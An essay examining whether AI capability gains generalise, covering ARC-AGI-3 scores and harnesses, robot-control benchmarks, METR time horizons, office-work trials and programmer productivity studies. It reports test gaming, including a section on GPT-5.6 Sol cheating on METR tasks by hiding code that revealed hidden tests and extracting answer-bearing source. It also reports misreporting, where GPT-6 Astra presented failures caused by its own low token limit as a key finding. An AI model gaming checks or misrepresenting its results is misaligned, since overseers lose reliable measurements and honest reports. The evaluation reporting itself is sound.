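If a company's choice of training decides what its model does well, the model may be good only at what the company chose. This is the strongest argument that the gains in coding and vision are narrow. It builds on the AI researcher François Chollet's point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can give a system skill at a task through training data or by building knowledge of the task into the software.

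Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. A system rates higher if it starts with less relevant knowledge, needs less experience, or copes with tasks that differ more from those it has met. Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after 50 hands and the other after five million. They have the same skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. This would change if the first program's developer had written a winning strategy into it.

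In his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says that training on the public web gave language models much wider knowledge than earlier systems had. But he says progress became piecemeal once developers had used most of the web. To improve a model in one programming language or one area of finance, they may have to find or generate a lot of relevant data, then clean and rephrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. Ng says people generalise much further from far less text and practice.

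Erik Larson, a critic of AI hype, goes further in Mind Matters' *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance*, arguing that engineers always reduce a problem to a fixed representation and a fixed procedure, and that this rules out open-ended thought. Since every computer program has both, no test result could count against this argument. Larson also took GPT-5 as evidence that larger models had stopped improving, but models have since improved. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 173.4.

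### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Chollet designed a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test learning rather than stored skill. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Rules differ between tasks and depend only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so remembering the answers to old tasks helps little.

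ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the grids but makes the rules harder. A task may combine several rules, or include a small key that gives each colour a meaning. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grid pairs with simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

GPT-4o scored about 5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, and OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% that December. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the benchmark's public practice tasks, which the rules allowed. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmarks, ran a contest on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and the best entry scored 24% at $0.20 per task. In February 2026, Google reported a score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not have to meet the contest's tight limit on computing.

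ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a player learns. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level of each game is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. A system that needs more actions than the baseline loses points, even if it completes the level.

People can solve every game, according to ARC Prize, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

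The next table shows how fast scores have risen. The first two scores come from OpenAI. Those for Opus 5 come from Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, and those for Fable 5.2 come from thezvi. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
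| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

### Why Astra has two scores

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. In July, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move.

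The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off. With the adapter, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the cost of the test fell from $26,098 to $18,817. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was switched off.

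Under the Standard harness, Astra unexpectedly scored higher with reasoning off (35.2%) than with reasoning set to low (17.5%). Without private reasoning, the model may do more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize didn't test this explanation.

The lower score is better for comparing models, because all of them face the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. But the higher score is more informative about whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because neither of the adapter's features contains any information about the games, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would struggle too.

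With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems would still need more actions than people even after they could finish the games, but now accepts that this was wrong for the leading models. Once these models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people.

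Coding can help a system learn a new task, because the system can write its guess about the rules as a program and test precisely whether the guess is right. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs, which the human testers could not do. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote others to handle combat and predict where patrols would move, and a script to check those predictions against what happened.

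### Is Astra generally intelligent?

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people may look back and decide AGI arrived at about this time, and that "it might be about this model". ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

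Some of the criticism was about how people reported the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain TNW still calls enormous. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, so better memory doesn't by itself explain Astra's near-perfect result.

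Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. OpenAI had given journalists an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6% before the launch and then published a higher one. ARC Prize's results include both 98.6%, at Astra's maximum reasoning setting, and 99.9%, at its third-highest. OpenAI may have switched to the best of six runs, but the lowest score was 96.7%, so the choice makes little difference here.

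Live Science describes the adapter as unavailable to rival developers, but TNW says it relies on documented features that any developer using OpenAI's models can call. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has since come close to Astra's score using Anthropic's own harness. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Opus 5 in the Strands harness. If the harness maker's figure holds up, Opus 5 could already learn these games when it scored 30.2% officially, and some of the later rise in the Standard column would come from models getting better at taking notes.

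Astra's progress on the games also didn't extend to every task. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its overall index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra's scores fell on banking support, scientific Python and reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks.

The most serious doubt is that the models may have practised on similar games. The games ARC Prize uses for official scores aren't public, so models are unlikely to have memorised them. But 25 public games show the format, and a developer could build thousands more in the same style. A model trained on those would still have to discover each new game's rules, but it might have learned only how to learn small grid games. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did this. Testing the models on a very different kind of task, such as controlling a robot, would be a useful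 check.

### Controlling a robot

In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not operate an off-the-shelf robot dog by itself. Ilie, Freeman and Troy, who tested it at Anthropic, report that it got stuck working out how to connect to the robot. Engineers usually control robot arms with specialised models trained on recorded demonstrations of a robot doing similar jobs.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for such models, with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Some tasks place up to 25 irrelevant objects on the table. Others test memory. In one, the robot watches another arm put objects into a basket and must then repeat the order.

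Anthropic says that on RoboDojo, Fable 5.2 beat other general-purpose models run in the same harness and most systems built to control robots. Hindustan Times reports scores of 64.9% for Fable 5.2, 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The best entry on the leaderboard in early November had a success rate of 68.9%, so Fable 5.2 was close to the best specialised models but probably not ahead of them.

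Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 is much better at robotics tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained", according to the announcement quoted by thezvi. The quoted claim leaves open whether Fable 5.2 was trained on other robotics tasks, and which RoboDojo tasks, if any, were new to it. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have checked the 64.9%.

There is independent evidence that general-purpose models can control robots, though it doesn't cover Fable 5.2. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues connected such models to robot arms at Apple (*On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, 2026). The model looks at camera images, writes code that calculates where the gripper should go, runs it, and looks again before deciding what to do next. The software connecting the model to the robot provides tools for measuring the scene but no ready-made routine for grasping or pushing.

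On RoboLab-120, a different set of simulated tasks, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 85.6% of attempts, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model on the leaderboard. With the same harness, replacing Opus 4.5 (November 2025) with Opus 5.5 (September 2026) raised the success rate from 35.2% to 82.8%.

The team also tried 12 tasks on a real arm, nine times each. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of the 108 attempts, while two strong specialised models succeeded in 49 and 30. When a collision stopped the arm, Opus 5.5 could recover, but a specialised model's attempt ended. Without that advantage, Opus 5.5 succeeded 94 times. In one attempt, a bottle was out of reach, so Opus 5.5 used a wooden spoon to tip it closer. However, the researchers designed the tasks themselves, and all 12 involved objects on a table.

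Opus 5.5 was also slow. Its successful attempts took an average of 280 seconds, including 211 seconds of reasoning, while the specialised models' successful attempts averaged 44 and 62 seconds. It can't change a movement after starting it, so it would do badly if an object slipped or moved.

### Learning from a known amount of practice

Opus 5.5 did much worse on RoboDojo, where it had no depth readings or camera calibration. At its first attempts it succeeded only 26.4% of the time. Bagherieh and colleagues then let it practise each task as follows:

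1. Four copies of the model attempt the task, each with the objects in a different arrangement.
2. The benchmark reports only whether each attempt succeeded.
3. One copy reviews all the attempts and saves useful advice and code in a folder.
4. Four copies read the folder and try again with new arrangements.

Practice was limited to 12 rounds, or 48 attempts, and the model's weights never changed. In one task, the robot had to stand a mahjong tile upright, but the instructions left out that the tile must also be the right way up. The model inferred the missing rule by comparing a failed attempt with a successful one. Its success rate on new arrangements rose from 10% to 100%.

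Across all 42 tasks, practice raised the success rate to 84.1%, above every entry on the leaderboard. That figure overstates the method's performance a little, because the researchers ran the practice five times per task and tested the result of the most successful run. The specialised models on the leaderboard also may not have had comparable practice.

A second experiment comes closer to what Chollet asked for. Opus 5.5 attempted each task once, in random order, and kept only advice that might help with any task on that robot. After 42 attempts, its success rate was 57.6%. After the first ten tasks, its success rate on the last twelve, which it had not yet tried, had risen from 24% to 47%. The model applied lessons from very little experience to new tasks, though these were on the same robot, and the researchers tested only one task order.

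Transfer from text to robots is less dependable. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on everyday situations, presented first as written descriptions and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but they often misunderstood their surroundings in the simulations, where Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use, but a model can evidently choose the right action in writing and still fail to carry it out through a robot.

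### Which parts of Chollet's argument survive?

One reply to Chollet is that it doesn't matter how a system got its skills. Ng himself expects piecemeal improvements, together with the limited generalisation models show, to keep driving rapid progress. If developers prepare data for most of the tasks people want done, users will have a generally useful system. This reply is more convincing for common tasks than for tasks involving software that only one company uses, or problems that first appear after training. In those cases, someone has to prepare more data or the system has to learn on the job. General-purpose models that are good at one skill tend to be good at others, but that doesn't show how well they would do in such cases.

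Another reply is that nobody outside a company can establish which tasks its model was not trained for. This makes claims of generalisation hard to verify, but it also keeps the sceptics' position from being tested, since they can attribute any success to undisclosed training. The Apple experiment avoids much of this problem. Opus 5.5's weights did not change over its 42 attempts, so the rise from 26.4% to 57.6% came from the notes it wrote along the way, whatever Anthropic had trained it on. Anthropic may have trained it to write good notes, but Chollet's definition gives credit for being able to learn from a few attempts.

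These results weaken the claim that such systems need a lot of new data for every new skill. Astra learned the rules of new games in fewer actions than most people, and Opus 5.5 improved at robot tasks after a few dozen attempts. Both received a computer signal when they succeeded, so neither result shows how well they would learn a job without clear feedback.

Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one still stands. In the Apple experiment, Haiku 5.5 was much better at using skills than at discovering them. After its own practice on RoboDojo, it succeeded 19.8% of the time, compared with 42.7% when it had notes that Opus 5.5 had written.

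It is also unclear how efficient the models are by Chollet's full measure, which accounts for what a learner already knows. ARC Prize counts only the actions taken in a game. Astra began each game with knowledge from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and perhaps with practice on similar games. A person also brings years of experience to a new game, but nobody can properly compare the two while companies keep their training data secret.

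## How long and how loosely specified a job can the systems finish?

The games and robot tasks in those experiments were short, and the model got an automatic signal when it succeeded. A job in an office may take days, and the person who asks for it may not know exactly what they want until they see a draft. Researchers have an established way to measure the length of the jobs that AI systems can finish, but they have only begun to test how well the systems handle vaguely specified ones.

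### Measuring a job by the time a person needs

METR, the nonprofit that asked maintainers to review models' patches, introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.
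2. The model attempts each task six times in a harness that limits its time and tokens, for a total of about 1,000 runs.
3. Software marks the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
4. A computer fits a logistic curve, which falls from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer.
5. METR reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve can be written as

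success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. It gives 80% when (*t* / *h*)ᵏ is a quarter.

METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures give a *k* of about 0.58, so the curve predicts that the model will succeed at 71% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks.

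A five-hour horizon means the task is hard enough to take a person about five hours. Agents usually finish several times faster. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could share them out. The timings come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

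### How fast the horizon has grown

METR has used two versions of its task suite. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models when it introduced suite 1.1, and most of the new values were within the old margins of error. Individual estimates still changed, so the table lists results from the two suites separately.

*tdko's Shortform*, by the forum user tdo (2025), quotes METR's original figures for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5. METR gives the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Most of the rounded values for suite 1.1 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026).

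| Model | Released | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 4 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 40 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 h |
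| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | at least 16 h |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in just under three years, doubling about every 4.7 months. METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026 it put the figure at 89 days for models since 2024, though it corrected an error in its curve fitting that March.

Each doubling of the time horizon doesn't represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going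 from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the easier range, so the rise from o1 to Opus 4.6 probably required more improvement than it would seem from the time horizons alone.

The human timings are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for this uncertainty. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because lengthening every task's time by the same factor raises the whole trend without making it steeper.

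ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR reports.

The latest values are the least certain, because the suite has few tasks that are too hard for the newest models. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is too wide to show whether progress sped up in early 2026. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours on suite 1.1 is unreliable.

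### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objects that a chart of 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. Opus 4.5's two horizons show how much the choice of success rate matters.

Suppose a model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its success rate would then halve with each additional stretch of length *h*:

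success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is the continuous version of the earlier example in which all 20 steps of a job have to succeed. The success rate falls to 80% when *t* / *h* = log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32, so the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, which is only 0.09 of the 50% horizon.

| Task length | Success if mistakes came at a constant rate | Success on METR's fitted curve |
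|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 71% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 6% | 30% |

Opus 4.5 thus does worse on short tasks than a constant rate of mistakes would predict, and better on long ones, probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for the model. A hypothetical model might have a 50% horizon of 40 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, with mistakes coming at a constant rate within each half. On the whole set, its 50% horizon would be just under four hours and its 80% horizon about 42 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. GPT-5's ratio on the original suite was also 0.18, with horizons of 137 and 25 minutes.

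METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest. The length of a job is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can do it.

Some of the flatness may come from errors in the recorded task times. If METR has recorded a three-hour task as a 30-minute one, a model that fails it will seem to have failed an easy task. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 is also uncertain, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. But even if the true value were only two hours, the ratio would be 0.23, still below 0.32.

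Many employers would want a success rate well above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

### A model that cheats

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. METR (2026) says it detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

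| How METR treats a cheating run | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | – |

The results differ so much because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%, and the suite has few of them. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. When it counted those runs as successes, the curve didn't fall to 50% until far beyond the task lengths the suite can measure.

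None of the three rules measures the model's true ability. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can underrate the model. Counting the run as a success overrates the model, because an employer who asked for a working program couldn't use the answer key instead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

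METR doesn't regard any of the figures as robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also points out that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend only on the model.

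### Longer and less tidy tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the graph is nearly useless for predicting whether AI will replace workers. He objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. METR itself had already listed many of the ways its tasks differ from real work. Software scores every task, so the tasks seldom call for judgment about what a good result is. The model doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a mistake. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

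These objections are reasons not to use the horizon to forecast employment. They are weaker objections to the trend, since nearly all the models were tested under similar artificial conditions. An agent that can complete a 12-hour task of this kind is more capable than one that can complete only a four-minute task, even if neither could do a person's whole job.

METR tried to address both the short tasks and the artificial ones when it updated its measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were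 still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff rated none of the designs useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Both results fit the idea that models learn best from tasks that a computer can mark. They also avoid Witkin's complaint about automatic scoring. However, a proposal has to impress METR's employees, who are experts in the narrow field of designing AI evaluations, and many professional programmers would probably fail that test too.

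A task that can be scored automatically can still be hard for models. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, to compare what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the results from July 2026. The score is the training time, which volunteers had already cut from 45 minutes to under two, so further gains required new ideas.

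METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each further 1% gain in speed. It let six models start from an already fast version and spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR then calculated the budget at which each model would achieve the same improvement as a person. The model is the better buy only below that budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR calls its figure for human costs very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

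### Doing the work of an office

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the capability index, has tested models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of tests with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather background information and use the organisation's tools, and Epoch AI assessed the results against criteria it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

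Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision, so the average doesn't mean that the systems could do 65% of the tasks.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, whereas a staff designer had made a simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a style or exercising judgment.

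The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, models will keep failing the test no matter how much of the office's work they take over.

In Hong's November trial, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard. This judgement comes from one small organisation whose staff assess work by their own preferences. People's first drafts often need revision too, like the human patches that METR's maintainers rejected. But the token-limit mistake was a serious reasoning error rather than a matter of taste.

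The Remote Labor Index applies a professional standard to a much wider range of work, using 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' post, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

GPT-5 is well over a year old, so these figures describe the systems of 2025, not current ones. GPT-5 could complete half of the METR tasks that take people around two to three hours, yet almost none of its freelance work was good enough. Its ability to finish long software tasks evidently didn't extend to most paid projects.

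### What the companies' own records show

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often agents succeed at jobs their own researchers give them. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that the familiar charts badly mislead people about real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

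For comparison, Naam uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the current rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, close to METR's trend. Extrapolating this way gives horizons 33 times as long as the one he finds at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one he finds at Google.

Part of that gap comes from how the two sides measure time. METR's timings come from people new to a task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave a three- to fourfold gap. Part of the gap also comes from extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon that Naam shows from METR's own tests is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. However, METR's tests used an older model, so the gap for current models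 could be larger.

The 80% level is also very sensitive to requests that no agent could fulfil. If 15% of researchers' requests are too vague or impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve like METR's, with *k* = 1, that would cut the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length but the 50% horizon by only about 30%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for faulty tools, and says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

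Naam also claims that progress on real work is much slower than the charts predict, at least for OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports more favourable results at lower success rates over a longer period.

| Time a person would need | Agents' success, March 2026 | Agents' success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

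In October, agents did better on the longer jobs than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of job at which they succeed 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. This is consistent with METR's four-month doubling time but doesn't confirm it. Both claims can be right if agents are improving quickly at hard jobs but still fail at a persistent share of short ones.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania quotes a critic outside METR who argues that METR's measurements and the capability index both show rapid exponential growth, and that extending the trends implies very advanced AI soon. Hanania replies with a chart from Naam. The critic is right that the trends are real, but extending them to all research work assumes that success carries over from self-contained tasks at a steady rate.

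In OpenAI's breakdown, agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

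Agents did far better at communication than at some kinds of programming, even though communication has no automatic test. These figures therefore don't fit the simple rule that models are good at code and bad at work a computer can't mark. The communication jobs may have been shorter, or their users easier to satisfy. Code for a large private system may also depend on knowledge that only its engineers have, which would make a job hard even when it comes with tests.

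OpenAI estimated all these rates for its own products, and it has reasons both to advertise them and to play down fears of runaway progress. The researchers may also have changed which jobs they delegate. The true gain would be larger than the table shows if they gave agents harder work as the models improved, and smaller if they learned which requests to avoid.

### Very large jobs with clear checks

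Although agents failed at a graphic or a pilot experiment, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had built a prototype operating system. According to the company's account in Hindustan Times, one engineer gave the model the task and an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, copies that each took on part of the work, and they wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The system starts up on a laptop, stores files permanently, and has its own core program, windows, a login screen, an installer, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network.

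A person working alone would need far longer than a few hours to write all that, so the project seems to contradict the horizons of minutes that Naam calculates. But an operating system is unusually well defined. Its parts have known functions, and engineers have published the code and manuals of many earlier systems, which the model may have memorized. Mistakes are also usually easy to notice, because the laptop fails to start or a saved file doesn't come back, and agents can then try again as often as the budget allows. In Epoch AI's experiment, by contrast, nothing crashed when GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, and the agent carried on.

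Many of the operating system's parts can also be built separately. METR counts a job divided between a thousand workers as a collection of shorter jobs. An operating system is harder to divide than a thousand maths problems, because its drivers, storage and windows have to work together. The project therefore shows an ability to plan and combine work, but it doesn't establish a time horizon of months or years.

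The resources were large too. If 1,000 subagents had run throughout the eight days, they would have worked 192,000 hours, about a century of full-time work for one person. The account omits how many ran at once, so the actual total may have been much lower.

MirrorCode, the benchmark in which an agent recreates an existing program, is a better-controlled example of the same kind of work because the original program defines everything the new one should do. Anthropic's engineer left more of the design to Fable 5.2, but a prototype that starts up and saves files could still be insecure, hard to maintain or unpleasant to use. Checking for those problems would require the kind of review that METR's maintainers gave to patches, but of far more code.

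## Do people who use these systems get more done?

Even a capable agent will slow its user down if explaining the job to it and then reviewing and repairing its code takes longer than doing the work by hand. This happened in METR's first randomised trial of AI coding tools. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 programmers to work on large public projects they had contributed to for an average of five years.

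The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

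Screen recordings show that programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions, which only the programmers knew. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.

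The trial therefore compared AI with people at their strongest. Becker and colleagues say the result is compatible with AI saving a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code, and earlier experiments did find time savings. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a small web server as fast as they could, and Becker and colleagues put the speed-up from GitHub Copilot at 56%. They object that the task was unlike most programming and probably resembled a lot of the model's training data. In field experiments at three companies, developers using AI completed 26% more tasks per week, and MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers benefited more.

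Michels and colleagues suggest that AI speeds up work on new code, and that the gain shrinks or reverses on mature code. That would reconcile most of these results, but none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test it.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

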